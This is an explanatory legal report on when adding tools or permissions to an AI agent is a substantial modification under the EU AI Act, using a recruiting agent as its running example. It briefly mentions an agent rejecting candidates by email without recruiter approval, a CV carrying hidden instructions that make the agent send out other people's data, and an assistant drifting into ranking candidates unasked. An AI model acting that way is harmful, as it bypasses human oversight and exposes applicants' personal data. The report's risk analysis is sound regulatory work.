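# When Giving an AI Agent New Tools Counts as a Substantial Modification

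## What is being decided, and what follows from the answer

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act takes its method from product safety law. Before a high-risk AI system first goes on sale or into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets legal requirements. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is roughly a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

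AI agents fit this scheme badly because their makers and users change them all the time. A company may connect an agent to its email server one week and replace the underlying model the next. The Act does not list which of these changes are substantial, so somebody has to judge each one.

### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the AI Act handles such systems, stresses that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions while humans check on them only occasionally.

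An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The developer gives it standing instructions that set out the goal and limits of the job. Tools are functions outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a code runner. Permissions determine which data the agent may access with each tool, which actions it may take, up to what limit, and whether a human must approve first. Memory is whatever the surrounding software stores and shows to the model later, since the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next.

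These parts work in a loop. The software sends the model the instructions, the task and a short description of every available tool. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool, giving the tool's name and inputs. The software checks the request against the permissions, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

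The rest of this report uses one example. A software company sells employers a recruiting agent that reads job applications, scores them against a job profile and drafts a shortlist. A recruiter then decides. The company is the provider, and each employer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity.

| Part | The recruiting agent in its original state |
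|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose AI model (one able to do many different tasks) from an outside supplier |
| Instructions | Compare each application with the job profile, score it, draft a shortlist |
| Tools | One function that fetches applications, one that fetches the job profile |
| Permissions | Read access only |
| Memory | Working notes for the current vacancy |
| Human role | The recruiter reads the shortlist and decides |

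Once the provider has documented this state and put it through a conformity assessment, it becomes the assessed baseline that later changes must be measured against.

Suppose the provider now adds an email sender. A developer adds a short description of the new function to the list that the model receives and connects the code. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training, don't change, so a test of the model alone would give the same results as before. But the agent can now email candidates, and if the permissions let it do so without approval, it can reject someone before a recruiter has opened the file. Combined with the existing tools, the email sender also lets the agent send outsiders personal data that it could previously only read.

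Gardhouse and colleagues recount an episode that suggests how much an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, at a loss. A second attempt with newer models and better oversight tools went much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Anthropic had changed models and tools together, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed to the improvement. The difference between the two workplaces is better evidence of the effect of surroundings, because the system was the same and only the setting changed.

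### How EU product law works

EU law regulates many kinds of goods, from toys to lifts to medical devices, in a similar way. Legislation sets fairly general requirements, and standards bodies write detailed technical standards. If a manufacturer follows the officially recognised standards, its product is presumed to comply. Before selling the product, the manufacturer assesses it, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking to indicate that it meets the applicable EU rules. Market surveillance authorities can then inspect products on sale and order corrections or withdrawals.

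The AI Act applies the same pattern to high-risk AI systems. A convenient place to look up the articles is the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training and testing data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Articles 47 to 49 add the declaration, the CE marking (in digital form for systems supplied digitally) and, for most systems that are high-risk because of their use, an entry in an EU database.

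National authorities usually supervise AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead supervises many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The recruiting agent runs on an unrelated company's model, so a national authority supervises it.

All this assumes a product that is fairly well defined. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU, so it happens only once. An ordinary update does not require the provider to start over, but a substantial modification does.

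### When an AI system is high-risk

Most of the duties that matter here fall only on high-risk systems, and Article 6 provides two ways of becoming one.

The first concerns regulated products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Software that steers a surgical robot is a plausible example.

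The second depends on use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Point 4 covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which describes the recruiting agent almost exactly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

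Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare for a human assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where the term covers automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as performance at work. Scoring applicants against a job profile is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, even if a recruiter makes the decision. The recruiting agent is therefore high-risk from its first day, with or without read access.

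General office agents are harder to classify. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most agents count as AI systems under the Act without necessarily being high-risk. The classification depends largely on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider presents in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote it. The guidelines are a consultation draft and would not bind courts even in final form, but they show which documents an authority would examine first.

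### Who carries out the assessment

The two kinds of high-risk system mostly have different assessors. For Annex III systems outside biometrics, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider assesses itself without outside involvement. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's reproduction of the relevant annex, says that the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that the design and development process matches that documentation. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied recognised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

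AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the product's own law, and for many products that means a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) corrects a common misreading on this point. Some product laws let a manufacturer who has applied recognised standards do without the notified body, and putting a high-risk AI system inside the product does not remove that choice, provided the standards or specifications applied also cover the AI Act's requirements. (Machinery now has an arrangement of its own.)

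For the recruiting agent, the same company decides whether a change is substantial and carries out any new assessment. An authority may disagree, but only afterwards.

### What follows from a yes

If the change is a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, whether the provider plans to sell the modified version to others or the current deployer keeps using it. The provider of the recruiting agent would have to repeat the internal control steps for the changed system and prepare documentation and a declaration that match it.

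A substantial modification can also move responsibility from one company to another. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. The original company is no longer the provider of that specific system. So if the employer's IT department, and not the software company, connects the email sender, the employer may become the provider. It would then need a conformity assessment, a quality management system and ten years of record-keeping, even if it thought it was only configuring software.

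The original company must still cooperate with the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, this now includes providing adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This will help sellers of general office agents, but it is of little use to the seller of a recruiting agent, because that agent was high-risk to begin with.

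A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing an agent's intended purpose. This happens, for example, if an employer takes a general-purpose office agent that was not high-risk and changes its intended purpose to sorting job applications. Nobody needs to show a substantial modification in that case.

### What follows from a no

A change that falls short of the threshold still triggers obligations. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date, so it must cover the new tool or permission. Throughout the system's life, the provider must also continue risk management and post-market monitoring, which is the routine collection and review of experience from actual use. Its quality management system must include procedures for handling modifications. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial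 modification, which suggests that lawmakers expected some of these to arise unplanned during operation. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant.

Answering no does not relax the requirements either. The recruiting agent must meet Articles 9 to 15 after every change, large or small, and a provider with reason to think that it no longer does must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The answer determines whether the provider must demonstrate compliance again through the formal procedure or may rely on the old demonstration plus an updated file. A provider that wrongly answers no is therefore relying on an assessment that no longer covers its product, even if the product is safe.

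### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the recruiting agent, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to those in regulated products. Parliament and Council postponed the dates because technical standards were late and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities. They did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but that article has little effect until the classification rules and the requirements apply.

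Whether a change is substantial also matters for systems already on the market at the relevant date. Article 111(2) leaves these systems outside the high-risk regime until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", a phrase that Recital 177 of the original Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If the software company puts its recruiting agent on sale in mid-2027, it can keep supplying the same design after December without a conformity assessment, but the first significant change after that date triggers all the duties at once. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

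### The Commission's position on agents

In its help desk entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent typically contains such a model and, because it usually has some form of interface, counts as an AI system. The Act's ordinary rules therefore apply, including the high-risk rules if an agent is classified as high-risk. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has invited tenders for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

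That answers whether the Act covers agents, but not when a change to an agent counts as a substantial modification. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents fall under the Act, but object that it tacitly assumes a boundary can be drawn around a system at deployment and that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent that gains tools every month satisfies neither assumption. The Digital Omnibus did little about this. It lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a new annex of codes that define which types of system a notified body may assess, but it left the definition of substantial modification and the duty to reassess unchanged.

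## Applying the AI Act's definition step by step

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions. It must come after the system has gone on the market or into service. It must be "not foreseen or planned" in the provider's initial conformity assessment. And it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Anyone judging a change to an agent can check these conditions in order and stop at the first one the change doesn't meet.

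Several words in the definition are open to dispute, and official guidance is late. Article 96 obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission announced them for 2026, along with guidelines on how suppliers, providers and deployers share responsibility, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of the announcement by EOC, a Cypriot organisation. By early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have published a draft on substantial modification. The draft guidelines it released on 19 May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents under EU Law* that by early 2026 the AI Office had also issued nothing specific on agents, autonomous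 tool use or changes in behaviour during operation.

The most useful substitute is *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, which Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. He finished it in June 2026, shortly before the Digital Omnibus became law. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the paper's series support or input. CERRE discussed the drafts with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, and attributes the views to Schnurr alone. Companies that update AI products often have an interest in a high threshold, and the paper recommends keeping routine updates below it. That interest is relevant when weighing the paper's views where the Act leaves a choice.

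### Is the system high-risk and already in use?

Articles 9 to 15 bind only high-risk systems, so adding tools to any other system cannot affect its compliance with them. A general office agent that is not high-risk can gain any number of tools without needing a new assessment, unless someone repurposes it for a high-risk use.

Much therefore depends on the classification. A provider may decide under Article 6(3) that its system only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk. As CERRE points out, the rule that turns a modifier into a provider then no longer applies either. If an authority later overturns the classification under Article 80, the provider has no assessed baseline to compare its changes against.

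The recruiting agent satisfies both conditions once the software company has first supplied it to an employer. Anything the company changes before that is ordinary development. Tests after that point are harder to classify. Software companies often test a new version by sending a random share of users to it while the rest stay on the old one. Suppose the company runs a tenth of its customers' vacancies through a version with the email sender. CERRE notes that one could describe this as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and only the second description triggers the duty to reassess.

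Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Candidates in the test group can miss out on a real job because of a mistake, so calling the trial research is not very convincing. A provider that has not arranged a test under Article 60 would do better to treat the start of the trial as the date of the change.

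A substantial modification can also take a system out of the high-risk category, since the definition does not require the change to increase risk. If the company removed scoring and left only a tool for booking interview rooms, the high-risk duties, including the need for a new assessment, would presumably end.

### Did the first assessment foresee the change?

A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification, even if it is large. CERRE therefore calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. A provider that assesses many variants at the outset does more work then, but it and its customers avoid later reassessments.

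The words "in the initial conformity assessment" suggest that a change counts as "foreseen" only if the provider examined it at that stage. Recital 128, which explains the provision, supports this by requiring that pre-determined changes to learning systems have been assessed at that time. On this reading, the provider must have looked at the change closely enough to conclude that the system would still comply after it. A product roadmap that mentions email integration would not be enough, because it shows only that the company expected the change. A line saying that communication tools may follow would also fall short. A description of an email sender that uses fixed templates and needs the recruiter's approval for every message, with test results, would have a good chance.

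The word "initial" also matters, because if a provider could add changes to the plan whenever it updated its technical documentation, almost any change could become a planned one the day before release. But recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system, so the reassessment is presumably that system's initial assessment and can include new planned changes.

### Does the exemption for learning systems cover new tools?

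Article 43(4) expressly exempts some changes to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Providers of agents would benefit if this exemption covered new tools.

The exemption for systems that continue to learn probably does not cover new tools added by a developer. Recital 128 explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A credit-scoring system that adjusts its own weights every night as repayments come in fits that description. Connecting an email sender does not, because a person makes the change and it gives the system a function it lacked. CERRE also discusses the exemption in terms of learning from user interactions and the operating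 environment, and adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

Memory is harder to classify. Under the Act, an AI system may show "adaptiveness" after deployment, and Nannini and colleagues argue that this includes accumulating memory and adjusting to feedback. An agent that remembers which candidates recruiters preferred, and scores later applicants accordingly, arguably continues to learn even though its model's parameters never change. The recruiting agent keeps notes only for the current vacancy, so it carries nothing over. If the company let it remember across vacancies, the company itself would be making that change, so the exemption would not cover it. The exemption might cover what the agent learned afterwards, provided that the company had set and documented the limits of that learning in its assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk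 agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

A provider that has planned a new tool does not need the exemption for learning systems, because the general definition in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes. A reasonable objection is that this reading seems to make the separate sentence on learning systems redundant, and lawyers presume that every sentence in a law has an effect. On that view, only providers of learning systems can clear changes in advance.

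The argument goes too far, because accepting it would remove the words "not foreseen or planned" from a definition that covers all high-risk systems. The exemption in Article 43(4) also has its own effect. Nobody can plan each adjustment that a learning system will make, and the exemption establishes that fixing the range of change beforehand is enough. Article 13 supports the same reading, since it requires the instructions for use to list any changes that the provider pre-determined at the initial assessment and does not limit this to systems that learn.

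CERRE also treats the two provisions as separate routes. In one example, a vendor recalibrates a hospital's surgical risk model on newer patient data, under a change plan that it declared in advance. CERRE considers this likely to fall outside the definition, even though the vendor, not the system, makes the change. The same reasoning should apply to a planned tool. A careful provider would still document the tool as fully as Article 43(4) requires for learning systems, because an authority would have little reason to accept less.

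### When is compliance "affected"?

Many changes to agents will be unplanned and won't alter the agent's intended purpose. Whether these count as substantial modifications depends on what it means for a change to affect compliance.

Read broadly, "affected" covers any difference in how the system meets a requirement, whether for better or worse. The text supports this reading. Article 3(23) does not qualify the word with "adversely" or "significantly". Recital 128 goes further and refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, with a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Neither is harmful in itself, and a company that moves its product to another operating system normally expects it to behave as before. The examples therefore make sense only if uncertainty about compliance is enough to make a change count.

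But almost every update would then count. A fix that reduces scoring errors changes accuracy, which Article 15 covers, and a clearer screen for recruiters changes human oversight, which Article 14 covers. Providers would have a reason to postpone both. CERRE warns against a reading so broad that companies stop improving their systems for fear of having to repeat compliance work. The recital also carries less weight than the article, since recitals help interpret EU law but are not binding on their own.

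The opposite extreme, treating compliance as affected only if the system no longer complies, would make the duty to reassess nearly useless. This reading sounds natural because a system either meets a requirement or doesn't, but a system that fails one cannot pass a new assessment, and its provider must correct or withdraw it anyway. The provider would also have to carry out most of an assessment to find out whether it needed one.

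The most defensible reading lies between these. A change affects compliance if it creates a real possibility that the system no longer meets a requirement, so that the old evidence is no longer enough to show compliance. This reading gives some weight to the recital's "may" but excludes trivial changes such as a new logo. CERRE suggests similar criteria, namely whether new functions bring new or heightened risks, whether performance against functional requirements changes significantly, and whether properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability change significantly. The qualifiers "heightened" and "significantly" are not in Article 3(23), but they have some basis in recital 128, which ties the concept to the established notion in EU product law. Under the Commission's general guidance on that law, the test is whether a change creates new hazards or a higher level of risk.

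A change that improves a system overall can still make it worse for some people, or make other systems worse. CERRE mentions a company that regularly retrains its hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications. Overall accuracy may rise while performance shifts between demographic groups, and a provider that looked only at the average would call this an improvement. In the hospital example, the recalibrated risk scores are more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use those scores as input, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to raise the alarm when a patient deteriorates after surgery. Their makers validated them against the old scores, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. CERRE uses this to show that the combined risk can change without a substantial modification of any single system. If an agent passes its results to other software,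 testing the agent alone would miss problems that its new results cause there.

An update can also make people worse at overseeing a system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how users learn over time when to trust a system and how to interpret its outputs, and how an update can make this knowledge wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a recruiter has learned that a score of 80 means a strong candidate, but after retraining it means an average one. The recruiter is now worse at checking the system's rankings, even if the rankings have improved. The paper accepts that many such updates need no new conformity assessment, and proposes telling users about changes that cross a set threshold of relevance. But human oversight is one of the requirements the definition protects, so testing accuracy alone doesn't show whether an update affects compliance.

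CERRE expressly names tools here. One of its two examples of a change that may affect compliance is a system that gains functions allowing it "to use external tools and operate more autonomously". It also proposes that guidance sort changes by where they occur:

- in the model, for instance through further training on different data
- in the surrounding system, for instance through external tools, new data sources or revised standing instructions
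- in the safeguards, such as input and output filters or safety thresholds
- in the organisation, such as who oversees the system and who monitors it after sale

Permissions do not appear by name, although a wider permission often both changes the system and weakens a safeguard. The sorting shows a provider where to look, but the provider still has to judge the effects of each change, because two changes in the same place may have completely different effects. Giving the recruiting agent a calendar of public holidays would probably not put compliance with any requirement in doubt. Giving it an email sender that it may use without approval affects compliance on all but the narrowest reading, because the original risk analysis does not cover wrongful rejections, the recruiter no longer reviews the score before the agent contacts the candidate, and an applicant could hide instructions in a CV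 to make the agent send out other people's data.

### When does the intended purpose change?

A change of purpose counts even if the system still meets every technical requirement. The Act defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use".

CERRE uses the example of a retailer to illustrate the difficulty. The retailer buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then makes or receives changes to the system.

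| Change | What makes it doubtful | CERRE's view |
|---|---|---|
| HR also uses the system for internal promotions, feeds it staff reviews and attendance data, and adds analysis of video recordings | Very little: the use, the data and the functions are all new | Likely substantial if the first assessment did not cover it |
| HR extends the system to all advertised jobs, with no new data or functions | The use stays within recruitment but affects more people | Open |
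| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | The risks may shift although no code or training data has changed | Open |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have anticipated the update | Depends on the first assessment |

The Act lists recruitment and promotion decisions as separate high-risk uses. CERRE assumes that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification, which seems right. It finds it ambiguous whether the extension to all jobs is also substantial, and asks the AI Office for guidance.

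Article 3(23) refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", which is whatever the provider wrote down, including context and conditions. Ranking candidates for finance director is outside that purpose if the documents specify entry-level shop jobs, but inside it if they cover recruitment for all positions. A rule that the purpose changes only when a system moves to another entry on the list would be easy to apply, but it does not fit this wording well.

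A provider could respond by describing the purpose as broadly as possible. It would then have to test more widely, since Article 10 requires data that suit the people and the setting for which the provider intends the system. A company that claims its system is for all positions in all industries needs evidence for all of them. This makes the broader, document-based reading harder to abuse than it first appears. Its weakness is that even a trivial widening of the purpose would count. An employer would hardly need a new assessment for opening a second shop in the next town, so some threshold of significance seems unavoidable too.

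Article 3(23) begins with "a change to an AI system", and the retailer example does not settle whether a new use alone meets that condition. If the retailer altered nothing and uploaded its own employees' CVs as if they were applications, this would look more like a breach of the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use than a modification. On that reading, an employer could not become a provider by accident in this way. The opposing argument is that the people affected face the same risk whether or not someone changed a setting first.

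The recruiting agent's email-sending tool raises a milder form of the issue. Sending rejections is still part of recruitment, but the company presented the agent as one that drafts a shortlist for a recruiter who decides. An agent that rejects candidates by itself no longer operates under those conditions. The company could not use the unchanged list entry to show that the purpose is the same.

### Who becomes responsible when a customer adds a tool?

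When a customer, rather than the software company, makes the changes, Article 25(1) can make the customer the provider on two grounds. Point (b) covers substantial modifications of a system that was already high-risk, and point (c) covers changes of purpose that make a system high-risk. The retailer that extends its ranking system to promotions falls under point (b) because the system was already high-risk. The Digital Omnibus changed neither point.

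In the first case, an employer uses the recruiting agent's settings page to switch on an email connector, a ready-made link to the employer's mail server. If the software company included the connector in its initial assessment, the change was planned and the employer remains a deployer.

The case is harder if the company added the connector later without assessing it. The better view is that the company modified its product when it released the connector, and the employer only used the product as offered. One can argue that the employer makes the modification, since its agent sends no email until someone turns the connector on. But then a customer would take on a provider's duties by relying on an option the provider itself offered. The better view holds only while the employer follows the instructions. If they require a recruiter to approve every message and the employer's IT department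 bypasses the approval step, the employer has made a change of its own.

Now suppose the employer builds its own connector through the agent's programming interface. The software company might have assessed that interface in advance for certain tools, such as those that only read internal data. A connector that sends email would fall outside that assessment. The employer must then answer the same questions the software company would, and it becomes the provider if the modification is substantial.

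The employer has to do this with much less information. Whether a change was foreseen depends on a conformity assessment that another company holds. The employer gains the right to see documentation under Article 25(2) only once it has become the new provider, and it is still trying to find out whether it has. The list of pre-determined changes in the instructions for use helps somewhat. If the list does not mention email, the employer should assume that the first assessment did not cover it.

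In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also gave teeth to the software company's duty to cooperate with a new provider. They put breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) on the list of infringements for which authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For smaller companies the lower figure applies.)

The software company may not know that it has a new provider to cooperate with. CERRE finds that a modifier has no direct obligation to tell the original provider what it has done, and it is unclear how closely a provider must watch its customers for modifications. The company could therefore send every customer an update without knowing that one of them has become the provider of its own variant. That customer would have to assess the update as a change to its own system, and may learn of it only after installation.

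#### The waiver and the duties of suppliers

The first provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly ruled out high-risk changes to its system. CERRE asks where the provider must say so and whether it must back the statement with technical barriers. Under the amended text, all of paragraph 2 "shall not apply" in this case, including the rule that the first company is no longer the provider of the modified system. Read literally, this means a company that prohibited high-risk changes would remain a provider alongside the customer that ignored the prohibition. The legislators very likely meant to waive only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, since the rest of the sentence mentions only those.

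Article 25(4) applies to suppliers even if no one has modified the system. A company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. The explicit mention of models is new. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open licence. For the recruiting agent, the software company needs agreements with its model supplier and with the vendor of any commercial email service it builds in. If an employer becomes the provider, it needs its own agreements.

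In June, CERRE identified a gap between the two paragraphs. A vendor of a general office agent can use the waiver to avoid the duty to cooperate, but Article 25(4) has no matching waiver. If a customer builds that agent into a recruiting system, the vendor may still have to help as a supplier. The final text of the Digital Omnibus did not close the gap, and the new fines make mistakes about these duties more expensive.

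#### Agents that drift into a high-risk use

Article 25(1)(c) works best when somebody decides on a new purpose, such as turning a general office agent into a tool for sorting applications. CERRE describes a less clear case, in which all employees have a general assistant and some in HR use it to summarise CVs, or to compare candidates systematically by skills and experience, while still ranking them by hand. Setting a low threshold for treating such use as a new purpose would turn a great many employers into providers of high-risk systems, while a high threshold would let an employer run much of its recruitment through an unassessed system as long as nobody stated that purpose.

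Tools make this problem worse. If the vendor gives the assistant planning abilities and access to company-wide systems, the assistant may start comparing candidates as a step towards a broader goal, such as staffing a project, even though no one has deployed it for recruitment. CERRE considers point (c) poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. Such a system also has no assessed baseline against which to measure the change. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines may therefore establish that the assistant is high-risk, but not whether the vendor or the employer made it so.

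### Is it still the same system?

The definition assumes that people can tell which system they are talking about. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) connects this to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose parts are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. Ferrario finds that the Act has an implicit test for a single system that changes over time. The conformity assessment establishes what the system is, monitoring tracks it, and a substantial modification marks the point at which it legally becomes a new system. But Ferrario finds no auditable criterion in the Act for deciding whether two systems that exist side by side are the same.

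Ferrario proposes identifying an AI system by its function, the set of requirements it must meet in its context (its "trustworthiness profile"), and a measure of how well it meets them at a given time (its "trustworthiness level"). A system remains the same between two dates if all three match, and two systems are the same at a given date if all three match. One example is a triage system in an emergency department. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own modifications through an interface. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed. Under Ferrario's test, the requirements have changed, so it is no longer the same system unless the provider had planned for this.

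The test has problems as a rule for deciding on updates. Performance measures rarely stay exactly equal, so the test needs a tolerance, and choosing one reopens the dispute about what it means to affect compliance. A single overall level can also hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another, but a provider must satisfy each of the Act's requirements separately. Ferrario offers the framework as a conceptual aid for auditors and does not claim to have validated it as a compliance procedure.

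The point about systems that exist side by side is more useful for agents, because customers configure them differently. Suppose forty employers use the recruiting agent. After a year, twelve have connected email, five have connected a calendar, and one has built a link to its payroll system. Article 25(2) refers to "that specific AI system", which suggests that one customer's version can be treated separately from the others. The recital on systems already on the market when the rules start to apply groups individual units by "type and model" as long as the design stays the same, but only for that transitional purpose. Neither passage specifies how much two configurations may differ before test results from one employer stop being evidence for another.

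Ferrario's test gives a sensible result here. An agent that can email candidates has to meet requirements that a read-only agent does not, such as never sending a rejection without approval, so results from the read-only version cannot show that the emailing version complies. For a single conformity assessment to cover all forty customers, the software company has to assess the combinations of tools and permissions it lets them choose.

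## How machinery and cybersecurity law test a change

Recital 128 links the AI Act's concept of substantial modification to the one already established in EU product law. The Commission explains the general concept in its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules last revised in 2022. Two newer laws define the term themselves. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrow and focuses on physical protection. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition uses almost the same words as the AI Act's, and the Commission has published detailed guidance on how it applies to software updates.

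### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The criteria appear in full in the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). An important change to a product already in service makes it a new product if:

- the change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee this in the initial risk assessment
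- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
- someone makes the modified product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that

All three conditions must hold, as the law firm White & Case notes in *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*. A garage door with a stronger motor is therefore not a new product if it is no more dangerous than before. The AI Act is stricter, since a change of intended purpose can count as a substantial modification without any added risk. The Blue Guide can help determine when a change affects compliance, but it cannot add a risk condition to the AI Act's rule on purpose.

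Software updates generally count as maintenance under the Blue Guide, according to the law firm CMS. An update can still make a product new, for example if it changes the original functions, type or performance in a way the manufacturer did not anticipate in its first risk assessment. For the recruiting agent, fixing a crash when opening PDFs would be maintenance. An email-sending tool that the manufacturer did not anticipate would meet all three criteria, because it adds a function, creates the hazards of wrongful rejections and leaked data, and reaches employers with the company's next release.

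The manufacturer of a product that counts as new must declare conformity again, but the Blue Guide does not require new tests or documentation for aspects that the change does not affect. Whoever made the change must show which parts of the old documentation still apply, and is responsible for the modified product's conformity even when relying on old tests.

This means reassessment takes less work than the phrase "new product" suggests. The rule is harder to apply to agents, though, because all of an agent's functions depend on one model. The model receives the description of the email-sending tool even when it scores an application, so scores may shift even though nobody changed the scoring. A provider that wants to keep its old accuracy results should rerun at least a sample of the accuracy tests with the new tool connected. It could still use its records of how it collected the test data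 unchanged.

### The Machinery Regulation's definition, condition by condition

The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

Article 3(16) covers changes made "by physical or digital means" to a machine that is already on the market or in service, so adding a software tool can qualify, as can adding a new motor.

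Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The AI Act has the same condition but ties it to the initial conformity assessment. Read literally, the Machinery Regulation, which has no such tie, would let a manufacturer rely on a plan it never assessed, such as a line in the manual saying that owners may later raise the speed. But Article 8 requires machinery to be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions, so a manufacturer that expects owners to raise the speed should have made the machine safe at the higher speed from the start.

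The change must also affect safety, either by creating a new hazard or by increasing an existing risk. Under the Blue Guide's second criterion the inquiry into risk would end there. The Machinery Regulation goes on to ask what the added risk requires. It must call for one of two kinds of protection:

- guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system
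- additional measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength

The safety control system is the part of the controls that carries out safety functions, such as cutting the power when someone opens a gate. Bolting a fence to the floor does not alter that system, so a change that requires only a fence is not substantial. A light curtain has to stop the machine when somebody reaches through it, so installing one usually means modifying the safety controls. A change can therefore make a machine more dangerous without counting as a substantial modification, as long as the existing protection is still enough or a simple barrier is enough to address the added risk.

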